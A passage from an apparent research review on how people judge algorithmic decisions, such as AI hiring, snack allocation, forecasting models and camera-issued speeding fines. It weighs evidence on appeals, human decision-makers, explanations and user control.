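| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
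| AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| 10 per cent wrongful rejections instead of 30 per cent | 28.5 |
| Human re-review after a rejection (an appeal) | 15.6 |
| The option of a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out) | 12.9 |
| A "meaningful explanation" | 12.8 |
| An independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

Participants chose 58 per cent of the systems that allowed appeals and 42 per cent of those that did not. These figures are averages over all combinations of the other features in the experiment, so they would differ somewhat in a labour market where, say, most systems made many mistakes.

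Having a human decision-maker mattered about as much to participants as removing two thirds of the wrongful rejections. The figure for screening is especially surprising, because a human who sees only the applicants the AI has passed cannot reverse its wrongful rejections. Participants may have overlooked this, or they may have cared mainly that a person made the final decision. An officer who checks photographs before fines go out is better able to prevent wrongful fines, because the officer sees the drivers the software would penalise.

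People can prefer one system to another without believing that either is legitimate. Participants also rated how acceptable each system was, and the features ranked in a similar order. On separate questions about AI hiring in general, their average rating was 2.85 out of 5 for the employer's right to decide this way and 3.24 for their own intention to apply. About 8 per cent doubted the employer's right but intended to apply anyway. An employer therefore cannot infer legitimacy from the number of applications, because people may apply despite such doubts, just as drivers may pay a fine they resent.

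### An appeal worth the same at any error rate

In the hiring experiment, people did not want an appeal more when mistakes were more common. An appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen by 15 percentage points when the error rate was 10 per cent, and the estimated change in that effect between error rates of 10 and 30 per cent was 0.1 points. This counts against the idea that people want an appeal because it corrects mistakes.

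A non-significant change is only weak evidence of no change, so Wang and colleagues used an equivalence test. Before examining the data, they chose 5 percentage points as the largest change they would still call negligible. For the appeal, they rejected both an increase and a decrease of 5 points or more, since the 90 per cent confidence interval for the change, −2.0 to 2.2 points, lay entirely between −5 and 5. The appeal would also have passed with a limit of 3 points. The opt-out, the audit and the explanation passed at 5 points too.

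By a rough calculation, the correction of errors accounts for at most about one seventh of the appeal's value. Suppose that this value has a fixed part and a part proportional to the error rate. When the error rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the proportional part grows by an amount equal to its size at 20 per cent. The top of the confidence interval for that increase is 2.2 points, so the proportional part would make up at most about 2.2 of the appeal's 15.6 points. People do not reason this exactly, but the result is far from what we would expect if they valued appeals only for correcting mistakes.

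The timing makes the result more telling. These participants were choosing before they knew their result, when instrumental motives tend to be strongest.

Even so, the experiment does not refute every instrumental account. Someone may want an appeal as a second chance at the job, whether or not the first decision was a mistake, and a guilty driver may want a second chance too. That motive is entirely self-interested, but it need not grow with the error rate. Wang and colleagues called the account they were testing "instrumental" in their original plan, but in the paper they use the more accurate term "error-correction".

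They also suggest that participants may have doubted that an appeal would work at an employer whose system made many mistakes, or may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. The format is also a concern, because a person comparing two tables of six rows can count the attractive entries without considering how one affects another. When asked afterwards, 92 per cent correctly said that the error rate had varied, but they may never have connected it with the appeal.

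Another comparison within the experiment supports the same conclusion and has the same weakness. Participants slightly preferred a human who received suggestions from the AI to one who saw only the applicants it had passed. Only the first could overturn a wrong rejection by the AI, so if participants were thinking about that, their preference should have grown with the error rate, but it changed by only 0.5 points.

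Accuracy plays a larger role in the evidence about courts, which are closer to enforcement than hiring systems are. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people thought human judges fairer than AI judges. A hearing before the AI judge and a more understandable decision both narrowed the gap. The rest of the gap seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the parties could speak or the judge understood them.

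These findings are compatible with those on hiring, since people may treat a human judge as evidence that a decision will be accurate and still value an appeal for reasons unrelated to the error rate. But Chen and colleagues' results make it harder to conclude that people want humans and hearings mainly as a mark of respect. An enforcer should probably expect both motives, though neither study can show how common each is among people who have actually received a penalty.

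### Whether an appeal and a human decision-maker reinforce each other

Wang and colleagues expected an appeal to matter more when a human was involved in the decision, because a human can act on what the applicant says. The opposite was also possible, since people who already have a human decision-maker might see less need for another human to review the case.

Whether an appeal matters more with a human involved depends on how the effect is measured. An appeal raised the probability of choosing a system by 2.5 percentage points more when a human was involved (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 4.7). But the difference was not statistically significant in a logit model, which measures effects on the odds of choosing a system.

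The two measures can give different results. Suppose an appeal always doubles the odds that someone chooses a system. If the chance was 25 per cent (odds of 1 to 3), it would rise to 40 per cent, a gain of 15 points. If it was 50 per cent, it would rise to 67 per cent, a gain of 17 points. The gain in points is larger in the second case even though the effect on the odds is the same. Participants chose AI-only systems 32 per cent of the time and systems with a human almost 60 per cent of the time, so the extra 2.5 points could largely result from measuring the effect in percentage points.

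The opt-out showed no interaction with human involvement on either measure. The safest reading is that the effects of an appeal and a human decision-maker are roughly additive. The evidence that one does not substitute for the other is stronger than the evidence that they reinforce each other, so a city that has officers decide its bus-lane cases should not assume that drivers will no longer care about an appeal.

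An explanation also helped slightly more when a human was involved, measured in percentage points, but not clearly so in odds. This differs from the German experiment by Henning and Langenbach, in which individual reasons helped automated decisions more than human decisions. Their participants read actual reasons, whereas the job seekers saw only the words "meaningful explanation" and had to imagine the content. The German result is probably the better guide to what a real notice would achieve. Wang and colleagues did not report how an explanation and an appeal combine, but their public data would allow a far more precise estimate than the loan experiment did.

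### Why a human mattered for the job and not for the loan

Human involvement had the largest effect of any procedural feature in the hiring experiment and no detectable effect in the loan experiment. In the other studies, its effect was between these two.

| Study | What the human does | Effect on people's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Yurrita and colleagues | Decides loan applications when the system has low confidence | None detected |
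| Martin and Waldman | Oversees a company's program | No gain over notice |
| Waldman and Martin | Oversees a government program with a known error rate | 11 points above notice, on a 200-point scale |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Decides, but usually relies on the algorithm alone | 0.20 points above full automation, on a scale from 1 to 7 |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Decides, and always does a separate analysis | 0.56 points above full automation, on the same scale |
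| Wang and colleagues | Decides, after the AI suggests or screens | Chosen 26 to 29 percentage points more often |

Wang and colleagues offer two reasons for the contrast with the loan experiment. The first is that the human's role differed. Their participants read that a human decides, whereas no human would have looked at most of the bank applicants' cases. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach best support this explanation, because they asked the same question about every procedure, and the gain over full automation nearly tripled when the human always did a separate analysis. But the human's role cannot fully explain the contrast, since a human who was only an overseer also helped in the study of government programs.

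Their second reason is that participants had to choose, which can magnify small differences. If everyone thought a human decision-maker very slightly better, and two systems were otherwise identical, everyone would choose the one with the human, even though they would rate the two almost equally. But having to choose also magnifies the effect of an appeal. It may therefore explain why the effects in the hiring experiment look so large, but not why an appeal mattered more than human oversight in the loan experiment and less than a human decision-maker in the hiring experiment.

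The questions may also have contributed. The loan experiment's procedural fairness scale covered things that an appeal offers directly, but not whether a person ought to make the decision. Wang and colleagues asked for an overall preference, so participants could express a simple dislike of being judged by a machine. The different jobs and questions together probably account for most of the reversal.

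This suggests that an enforcer will gain little acceptance by putting a supervisor in the background unless people know that the software makes mistakes, and may gain more by having a person visibly decide each case. The decisions themselves may not improve, however. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024) in which adding a human made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate.

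### How far the result outweighs the procedure

Participants in the hiring experiment chose a system before any system had judged them, so they had no outcomes to react to. *AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of an outcome and of an explanation. Its 929 participants, all in Germany, imagined that an AI system was allocating tasks at work, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. In each case they entered their preferences, waited while the system appeared to collect those of 40 other people, and learned whether they had got what they wanted. Each participant got what they wanted in two of the four cases.

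Some participants received no explanation, some a short account of the factors the system had used, and some a long technical description with a diagram of a neural network. The researchers expected the short account to work best, especially after a bad result.

Winning improved every judgment. On scales from 1 to 5, it raised the perceived fairness of the result by 1.44 points, the perceived fairness of the procedure by 0.83, acceptance of the decision by 0.69 and trust in the system by 0.65. Winners rated the procedure as fairer than losers did, even though it was the same for both. The explanations had no detectable effect on any of these judgments, even among people who had lost.

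This probably exaggerates the gap between result and procedure. Every participant both won and lost, which made the contrast obvious, but saw only one level of explanation. Neither explanation told participants why they in particular had lost, the kind of reason that worked best in Henning and Langenbach's study. Esch and colleagues report Bayes factors strongly against any effect of explanation, but they used their software's default assumptions about the size of the effect, and very broad assumptions tend to favour a finding of no effect.

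Martin and Waldman offer a fairer comparison for appeals, since their participants saw scenarios with and without each feature. In the survey that varied both outcome and governance, a bad outcome lowered ratings by 27 points and an appeal raised them by 8, so the outcome had about three times the effect. The ratio would differ in other settings, and these participants were judging what had happened to someone else.

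An enforcer cannot make the outcome favourable for everyone without giving up enforcement, but it can change how it treats people who will be fined either way. Because the outcome effect is so large, a survey of people who have appealed is also easy to misread. Drivers whose fines the council cancelled will tend to call the appeal fair, so the council could raise its average score by cancelling more fines, including deserved ones. To learn whether a new form of appeal is more acceptable in itself, the council would need to compare drivers who lost under the new procedure with similar drivers who lost under the old one.

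## Sharing goods by algorithm: explanation first, then power to change the result

In the loan and hiring experiments, someone other than the person affected made the final decision on appeal. Lee and colleagues let participants change the result themselves. The participants were dividing snacks, so nobody was accused of anything, but the decision was real because they took home whatever they received.

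### Three ratings of one division

A city office in the United States had asked the researchers for a tool to help non-profit organisations share donated food. The researchers tested the idea in a laboratory with 71 people, in 23 groups of two to seven. Each group had between three and twelve items to divide, such as crisps, canned drinks and chocolate bars. Without talking to the others, each person entered points on a public website, Spliddit, to show how much they wanted each item. The website's algorithm then divided the items. A person's total is the number of points they gave to the items they received, and the algorithm looks for the division in which the product of everyone's totals is largest. This discourages very lopsided divisions, because one total near zero makes the whole product small.

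Participants rated the fairness of the division three times, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the first rating after seeing only who got what. The researchers then explained the algorithm step by step and displayed a table of everyone's points and items, and participants rated the division again. Before the third rating, each person could try out other divisions on a laptop, and the group discussed them and could adopt a new one.

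Lee and colleagues report the ratings separately for people who initially rated the division fair (6 or 7) and for everyone else. In the table below, the rows for all participants are weighted averages of the two groups' ratings.

| What participants rated | Result only | After the explanation | After the power to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share, if first rated fair (44 people) | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
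| Own share, if first rated less fair (27 people) | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Own share, all participants | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
| Whole division, if first rated fair (28 people) | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Whole division, if first rated less fair (43 people) | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |
| Whole division, all participants | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |

After the explanation, satisfied people became less satisfied and dissatisfied people became more satisfied. Grouping people by their first rating exaggerates both changes, because an unusually high or low rating tends to be followed by one closer to the average. Among all participants, the explanation lowered ratings of their own share by about 0.2 points and raised ratings of the whole division by about 0.25. The last phase raised these ratings by 0.8 and 0.9 points, respectively.

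Lee and colleagues conclude that outcome control "universally improved perceived fairness". That is right compared with the ratings just before it. But for people who had been satisfied at the start, outcome control only reversed the drop after the explanation, returning them to their first rating. They had little room to go higher because the scale stops at 7.

### Why the explanation cut both ways

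Interviews with each participant suggest that the explanation cleared up some false suspicions. One woman had received more than the other person in her group and wondered if this was because of her sex, until the table showed that the other person had wanted only certain items. Another participant felt sorry for a man who got two items the participant disliked, but stopped worrying after seeing how many points the man had given them.

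The same table also showed that shares were unequal. Thirty people described uneven totals as unfair, and in one group a member's total was only about a third of the others'. Some participants who had received their first choice had assumed that everyone else had too, and they thought less of the division once they learned otherwise.

Eight people disagreed with the algorithm's definition of fairness once they understood it. One would have preferred a smaller gap between the highest and lowest totals, even if the totals were lower. He did not object to the rule when he first read it, but he did when he saw how it affected his group. Explaining the rule step by step did not by itself persuade people that the result was fair, but it gave them something specific to disagree with.

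Enforcers should therefore not expect every explanation to raise acceptance, whatever its content. A photograph may satisfy a driver who doubted that the car was ever in the bus lane, but infuriate one who learns that it was there for only two seconds.

The explanation also moved blame from the algorithm to the participants. Forty-two people described seeing how their own points had led to the result, and 12 blamed a poor result on whoever had entered the points badly. Lee and colleagues suspect that their table encouraged this, because it showed the points and the items but not the algorithm that used the points to allocate the items.

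Some of that blame was undeserved. Participants discovered only afterwards that they had used different strategies, with some spreading their points widely and others putting them on one or two favourites. One man objected that strategy should not make so much difference to what people received, but it did under the method the designers had chosen.

A photograph of a car in a bus lane similarly directs attention to the driver. That focus is reasonable if the signs were visible and the camera's clock was right, but the photograph may not show either. An explanation that covers only the driver's conduct could make a wrongful fine easier to accept.

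### What the power to change the division added

Only five of the 23 groups changed the algorithm's division. The other 18 kept it and also considered it fair by the end, so a better share cannot explain most participants' higher ratings.

Seventeen people said that trying out alternatives had convinced them that the algorithm's division might be the best available, since every change they tried made someone worse off. Others credited the conversation; 45 said it helped them understand the others' preferences better, and 26 valued having their own acknowledged. In one group, a woman explained that she wanted an item for a flight, which points alone could not have conveyed, and another member decided that she should definitely have it.

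These accounts make it hard to attribute the increase to control itself. Every group saw the explanation first, then received the power to change the division and a chance to discuss it together, so no group had one without the other. The discussion alone might have produced the whole increase, much as students in the 1990 experiment on voice rated a procedure as fairer when they could speak, even if only after the decision. Participants were also answering the same questions for the third time and may have guessed which way the researchers expected their answers to move.

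To separate these causes, a study would need some groups that discuss a division they cannot change and others that can change it without discussing it, each with and without an explanation. It would also need many more groups, because members of a group influence one another, so their ratings are not independent. The present study supports only the claim that a combination of exploration, conversation and control made people happier with a division that had already been explained to them.

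The explanation may have made control harder to use. Eleven people found it difficult to go against the displayed totals. In one group, a participant with a single item wanted to give it to someone who valued it more, and the recipient agreed. When a third member pointed out how far the giver's total would fall, the recipient grew uncomfortable and the group left the division unchanged. Seven people felt unable to complain because they had done well according to the numbers. Drivers might also hesitate to contest a fine that arrives with a figure for the camera's accuracy, even if they know something the camera did not record.

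### When the person with control is the accused

Everyone with a stake in the food was in the room, so anyone who wanted a change had to persuade the people it would hurt. A driver who could cancel a fine would not have to persuade anyone, because the bus passengers the driver delayed would not be there to object.

Participants in the laboratory accepted the division partly because they looked for a better one and failed to find it. A driver trying out alternatives to a fine would find a better result immediately, so one of the main ways control seemed to work in the laboratory would be missing.

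Drivers who can choose a course instead of a fine still face a penalty, and a group vote on a ban can include the people harmed. The vote is closer to what Lee and colleagues tested, but the accused could be outvoted, which would leave them with voice but no real control. The snack study cannot show how well either would work.

### A swap that evens out the points

A change that feels fairer can also make a division worse by the algorithm's own standard. Suppose Ana and Ben each distribute 100 points across four items.

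| Item | Ana's points | Ben's points | Algorithm's division | After a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 45 | 30 | Ana | Ana |
| Nuts | 30 | 15 | Ana | Ben |
| Crisps | 15 | 40 | Ben | Ben |
| Lemonade | 10 | 15 | Ben | Ana |

The algorithm's division gives Ana 75 points and Ben 55. The product of their points, 4,125, is the largest that any division of these items can give. Ana and Ben notice the 20-point gap and swap the nuts for the lemonade, which leaves them with 55 points each. Anyone who objects to uneven totals, as many participants did, will probably consider this fairer.

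But the new division is no longer efficient, a property the algorithm guarantees. A division is efficient if nobody could get a set of items they value more without someone else getting a set they value less. Here, swapping the nuts back would give Ana 20 more points without taking any from Ben. The new division still has another property the algorithm guarantees, envy-freeness. Ana and Ben each value their own items at 55 points and the other's at 45, so neither would want to trade places.

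Now suppose that Ana asked for the lemonade because she had forgotten about a long flight when she entered her points. If she would now give it 35 points, the swap raises her true total from 75 to 80, and Ben still loses nothing. The screen would show a loss because it uses her old points. The same swap can therefore make a division worse or better, depending on whether the people making it have information that the algorithm lacks.

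What counts as a good division depends largely on what the people sharing want, unlike whether a car was in the bus lane at 8:40. Forecasting experiments are therefore a better guide to how control affects accuracy, because researchers can check each answer against the truth.

### Forecasters who could adjust a model

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict American pupils' percentiles on a standardised mathematics test, where a pupil's percentile is the percentage of pupils with a lower score. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They could also use the forecasts of a statistical model, which they knew to be wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

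In the first study, with 288 participants, 32 per cent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. Among participants who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it, as did 73 per cent of those who could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts. Both groups with some control made smaller errors on average than the group with none.

The amount of control hardly mattered, as long as people had some. In a second study, with 816 people online, 47 per cent chose the model when they could not adjust it. The share was 71 per cent when they could adjust it by up to 10 or up to 5 percentiles, and 68 per cent when the limit was 2. Wang and colleagues cite this as a sign that people want some control rather than more of it, which fits their own finding that job seekers valued an appeal as much when the error rate was low as when it was high. This is also a little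 worrying, because an enforcer has little reason to offer more control if a token amount is enough to win people over.

The effect also occurs with human forecasts. In another experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting people make small adjustments raised the use of another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent, and the use of an algorithm's from 46 to 69 per cent.

Accuracy rose because people used the model more, not because they improved it. The clearest evidence comes from the second round of a third study, with 818 people. Participants who relied on their own judgement were wrong by 24.5 percentiles on average, and those who adjusted the model as much as they liked were wrong by 20.3. The error was 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged and 17.9 for those who could adjust it by at most 10 percentiles, with no detectable difference between these two groups. Participants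 chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in skill. However, the researchers randomly offered people either limited or unlimited adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors.

Round numbers close to these illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the average error is 18 percentiles for the model, 19 for the model with people's adjustments, and 25 for people alone. If 47 per cent of people use a model they cannot adjust, the overall average error is 0.47 × 18 + 0.53 × 25, or 21.7. If letting them adjust it raises use to 70 per cent, the average falls to 0.70 × 19 + 0.30 × 25, or 20.8, even though the adjustments make the model less accurate. Allowing adjustments lowers the average error only if it raises use above about 55 per cent. If everyone had to use the unadjusted model, the error would be only 18.

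Like people obliged to use the model, drivers cannot refuse to be judged by the camera. Giving them control over the result therefore cannot improve accuracy by getting more of them to use the system, only through the adjustments they make. The forecasters were also paid to be right, whereas a driver gains from cancelling a fine whether or not it was deserved. The benefit Dietvorst and colleagues found is more relevant to officials who can choose whether to rely on the software.

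### When the human makes the decision worse

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same forecasting task but removed the advantage of choosing the model. Its 292 participants, most of them students in Zurich, chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from another person. The researchers selected pairs of recommendations that were almost identical and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average. For 108 participants, the chosen recommendation became the final forecast, while the other 184 could change it as they wished.

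Participants preferred the algorithm in 66 per cent of choices when they could not intervene, and letting them intervene raised this by 7 percentage points. It also raised the average error slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants did not notice the loss of accuracy, and those who could intervene reported more confidence in their forecasts, at 48 on a scale of 100 compared with 41.

The two experiments agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, unlimited adjustment tended to make a decent forecast worse. Dietvorst and colleagues still found an overall gain because participants who didn't use the algorithm had to rely on their own, poorer judgement. In Zurich, the alternative was as good as the algorithm, so using the algorithm more did not offset the harm from adjustment.

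Participants changed 63 per cent of the recommendations, so they did not simply approve whatever they saw, but they did not focus on the largest errors. Sele and Chugunova counted a recommendation as a large error if it was wrong by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed 60 per cent of the large errors and 64 per cent of the other recommendations. Their changes were also smaller for the large errors (9.6 percentiles against 11.3).

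The participants had only the facts that the algorithm had already used, so the result is weaker evidence against human oversight than it may seem. A model's largest errors will often concern pupils whose scores were unusual for their profile, and a person who sees only the profile can't tell which pupils those are. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments can improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. A driver who pulled over for an ambulance might have such information, and an appeal with new evidence can use it while leaving the decision to somebody with no stake in the fine.

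### Newer tests of control and explanation

Unlike the snack study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) varied control and explanation independently. Its 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would hire in a given hour, with help from a model that was wrong by about 80 bicycles on average. Some could not adjust the model's predictions, some could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles, and others could see them and use them freely. Within each group, some participants also saw graphs of how the weather, the time and the type of day affected the predictions.

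When participants could make limited adjustments, 74 per cent chose the model, compared with 51 per cent when they could make none. The graphs made no detectable difference: 64 per cent of those who saw them chose the model, as did 60 per cent of those who did not. The average error was 128 bicycles for people who could make no adjustments, 110 for those who could make limited ones and 100 for those with free use of the model. Control thus improved accuracy again by leading more people to use the model, though even those with free use did worse than the model's usual error of 80.

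Bohlen and colleagues found no sign that explanation and control changed each other's effect on accuracy, but their experiment was too small to rule out a modest interaction. They calculated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect even the small effect that the graphs seemed to have on errors. The graphs also described the model in general rather than explaining individual predictions. In the German study of official notices, general criteria likewise did less for perceived fairness than reasons about the applicant's own case.

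In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) only partly replicated the finding that control over the result makes people readier to use an algorithm. They also tested process control, which gave users a say in how the model was built. Choosing the type of algorithm made users readier to use it, but choosing which facts it would use did not. Combining control over the process and the result worked no better than either alone, which suggests that the two substitute for each other rather than reinforce each other.

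In three experiments reported in *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration*, Westphal, Vössing and colleagues gave users both explanations and the power to adjust a system's recommendations. *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* reports that the power to adjust increased users' trust and their compliance with the recommendations. That study distinguishes this direct control from third-party control, in which a human supervisor approves the system's output. The forecasting experiments all concern direct control by the user, so they provide little evidence of how people would react to a supervisor they never meet.

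None of these tasks involved deciding whether someone was guilty. Two experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) came closer. Participants judged defendants accused of various crimes, with support from what they believed was an AI system, and wrong advice from the system affected their judgements. An official who sees the software's verdict while hearing a driver's appeal may be influenced in the same way, and would then be a weaker check on the software than the driver thinks.

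## Speed cameras: adding an explanation to an automatic fine

In 2017, researchers in the Australian state of Queensland tested the effect of sending drivers a letter of explanation with their speed camera fines. Unlike the participants in the experiments on loans, hiring and forecasting, these drivers had received a real penalty. The researchers followed more than 16,000 of them for a year and recorded their behaviour but not their opinions.

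### How a camera fine works

Fixed and mobile cameras measure a vehicle's speed at one place, while a point-to-point system calculates its average speed between two places. If the vehicle was over the limit, the Queensland authorities post its registered owner a notice detailing the alleged offence. The owner can pay, name someone else as the driver, or dispute the fine.

Newer cameras detect drivers holding phones. *Camera or cop* (Truelove, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes Queensland's system. Software examines pictures of every passing driver and deletes those that show no sign of a phone. A person checks the rest before any notice goes out, and a driver who objects to the notice can go to court. In 2022, cameras led to 312,945 fines for phone use across Australia, compared with 49,397 issued by police officers.

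In Britain, speeding is a strict-liability offence, so drivers are guilty whether or not they meant to speed. Drivers can dispute a fine to correct a misread number plate, but they have little chance of being excused because of their reasons for speeding. Offenders also get penalty points, and 12 points within three years normally means losing their licence.

### Consistent but unfair

*Techno-Fix Versus the Fair Cop* (Wells, 2008) studied British drivers' complaints about speed cameras through online forums, focus groups with 29 drivers and observation of 20 sessions of a speed awareness course. Many drivers thought the cameras were too consistent. They wanted to explain themselves to a police officer with the discretion to consider the circumstances, and they assumed an officer would charge only people who were a serious danger.

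Consistency is one of Leventhal's rules of fair procedure, but it depends on which cases count as alike. A camera treats two drivers doing 38 mph in a 30 mph zone the same way, even if one is passing a school as children leave and the other is alone on the road at three in the morning. Drivers who judge speeding by its danger will consider that inconsistent.

These drivers also wanted a voice partly to avoid the fine. They may have been comparing the camera with a more lenient officer than they would meet. Truelove and colleagues interviewed 26 Queensland police officers about phone offences, and many said they always issued a fine, because police rules treat phone use and speeding as matters of life and death. The officers did ask whether there was an emergency, and a few described judging unclear cases individually. The British officers whom Wells's drivers had in mind may have been more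 flexible.

Other complaints had little to do with voice. In *Speed limit enforcement as perceived by offenders*, Corbett and Grayson (2010) analysed 927 comments that British drivers with penalty points had added to a postal survey. Over a quarter were about speed limits, signs or the placing of cameras. In another 15 per cent, drivers called the points system unfair, and in 11 per cent they said cameras existed to make money. Only 7 per cent were positive. However, people with a grievance are more likely to add comments, and 53 per cent of the surveyed drivers with points supported using cameras to reduce casualties.

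One of these drivers had collected 15 points in a fortnight by speeding five times in the belief that the limit was 40 when it was 30. A police officer would probably have corrected the mistake at the first stop. A notice sent by post can explain the offence just as clearly, but it can arrive too late to prevent the next one.

Not everyone dislikes the cameras' consistency. Lyndel Bates and colleagues surveyed 237 young Queensland drivers and found that those who considered cameras neutral reported less speeding, while perceptions of voice, respect and trustworthy motives made no detectable difference. This doesn't contradict Wells, who studied objections to cameras rather than what predicts speeding.

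Corbett and Grayson recommended telling drivers more about how authorities set limits and choose camera sites, and where the money from fines goes. Many drivers thought the police profited from fines, although most of the money went to the Treasury. The suspicion had some basis, because between 2002 and 2007 the police and local authorities could recover the cost of cameras from the fines.

### The Queensland letter

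The Queensland Speeding Engagement Trial (Bates and colleagues, 2023) tested an explanation of this kind. In August and September 2017, the researchers randomly allocated batches of speeding notices to two groups. After removing incomplete records, they were left with 7,946 drivers who had received the usual notice and 8,209 who had received the same notice with a letter.

The letter gave the number of people killed and injured in speed-related crashes in Queensland and described how the police try to reduce these deaths and injuries. It explained that the authorities set limits to prevent serious collisions, and that money from camera fines pays for road improvements, safety education and blood products for the health service. Every notice already described the alleged offence, and the letter added reasons for the rule and the fine but no evidence about the individual driver.

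Bates and colleagues compared each group's official traffic records for the 12 months before and after the notice. Among drivers aged 25 and over, the letter reduced further speeding offences by 11 per cent. To use an invented figure, if 1,000 such drivers would otherwise have received 300 more speeding fines in a year, sending them all the letter would prevent about 33. The researchers found no effect on speeding by drivers under 25, or on other offences, such as failing to stop at a stop sign, in either age group.

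The positive result came from one of four main tests. Even if the letter had no effect, four independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would have about a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result. The separate results by age also don't show that the letter works less well on young drivers, because that would require comparing the two effects directly.

Allocating notices in batches makes the result less certain. A batch may come from the same day or the same cameras, and drivers caught in the same place may have similar habits. Each additional driver in a batch then adds less information than one allocated separately. Statisticians estimate the loss by multiplying the variance of the result by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of drivers in a batch and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes.

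Suppose each batch held 100 notices and the correlation was only 0.01. The variance would nearly double (1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99), and the 16,155 drivers would give about as much precision as 8,100 drivers allocated one by one. Comparing each group with its own past removes lasting differences between batches, but not differences that arise later, such as from a new camera on a road that many drivers in one batch use. Bates and colleagues do not mention correcting for batches, so the true margin of error may be wider than the one they calculated.

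### What may have slowed the drivers down

The researchers designed the letter to make the fine seem fairer, but they did not ask drivers whether it did. They acknowledge that drivers may simply have learned more about the link between speed and crashes. Every letter contained both an explanation of how the system works and a plea for safety.

Alternatively, a letter from the police may have made drivers feel watched. Bates and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the letter had no effect on young drivers or on other offences. But a letter about speed cameras could easily make people more wary of speed cameras without changing what they do at stop signs. The records also include only speeding that the authorities detected, so a driver who learned to brake for cameras would look the same as one who slowed down everywhere.

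The records are tied to the registered owner, who may not have been driving. Owners could transfer a fine to someone else, and the researchers could not tell when they had. If transfers were equally common in both groups, they would probably make the letter look less effective than it was.

Both groups had the same right to dispute the fine, so the trial estimates what an explanation adds when people can already appeal. It cannot show whether an easier appeal would have had a larger effect or made the letter more effective. The researchers had records of offences but not of disputes, so they could not tell whether the letter changed how many drivers contested their fines. Fewer disputes would save everyone time if the drivers who were put off were guilty, but would leave more wrongful fines standing if they were innocent.

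Savigar-Shaw and Wells, in *Enveloping the research evidence*, suggest including contact details in police warning letters so that recipients can reply and have some voice. With a fine, the reply would come after the decision, though in the 1990 experiment even voice after a decision made the procedure seem fairer to the students. But a driver who writes back and gets a standard reply may feel worse than one who was never invited to write.

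### Similar letters in England

The Queensland letter borrowed from one that West Midlands Police had developed with the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that applies psychology to public policy. The West Midlands letter showed a roadside memorial and gave the number of people killed by speeding drivers. *How are experiments in the Midlands leading to safer streets* (2018), a post on the What Works blog, reports that in a randomised trial with over 15,000 participants, this letter led to more payments, far fewer court cases and less reoffending.

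These results were wrong. In a 2021 correction, the Behavioural Insights Team said its analysts had not properly accounted for a sudden dip in prosecutions during the trial and had made errors in their code. The corrected analysis found no significant effect on prosecutions or reoffending. The team found the mistake because a repeat of the trial with London's Metropolitan Police also showed no effect.

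A second repeat, in Sussex, did find an effect. East Sussex County Council's *Understanding how to reduce crashes and save lives* describes how the council and its partners randomly sent speeding drivers an old or new notice with an old or new leaflet. The new notice used simpler wording and made it clearer that the recipient had to name the driver. The new leaflet showed the scene of a fatal crash and gave the reasons for speed limits. Drivers who received both new documents were 23 per cent less likely to reoffend within six months than those who received both old ones.

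With all four combinations, the Sussex trial could have shown what each document achieved alone and whether they reinforced each other, but the council gives a figure only for the two together. The council also sent a New Year letter to about 55,000 people caught speeding in the previous three years. Each letter included a photograph of the recipient's car breaking the limit. Recipients were 8 per cent less likely to speed in the next 12 months than drivers who did not receive the letter. The Queensland letter lacked this kind of individual evidence, but the Sussex photograph came long after the fine, so it worked as a reminder rather than as grounds for the decision.

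Letters can therefore reduce speeding, but not reliably. The successes are also hard to credit to fairness, because the letters and leaflets relied heavily on fear and sympathy.

### Explanations from a police officer

The Queensland letter also drew on an earlier trial in the same state, in which police officers gave the explanation in person. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to the usual procedure or a new script. The usual test took about 30 seconds, with almost no conversation. Officers using the script told drivers they had been stopped at random, talked about road deaths, invited questions and thanked them.

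Drivers who heard the script were 1.24 times as likely as the others to say that the stop had changed how they thought about drink-driving. They were also more satisfied with the police, by 0.18 of a standard deviation, and reported slightly more compliance (0.07). These gains are small, and only about 13 per cent of drivers returned the survey. Most drivers also pass the breath test and lose only a few minutes, so the trial does not show how courtesy affects people who have just received a fine.

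A trial in Adana, Turkey, by Sahin and colleagues (2017) is closer to that situation because its 458 drivers had been speeding. Those whose officer followed a fair-treatment script had a better opinion of the encounter, but not of the traffic police in general. If camera letters work the same way, they might make a fine easier to accept without increasing support for the cameras.

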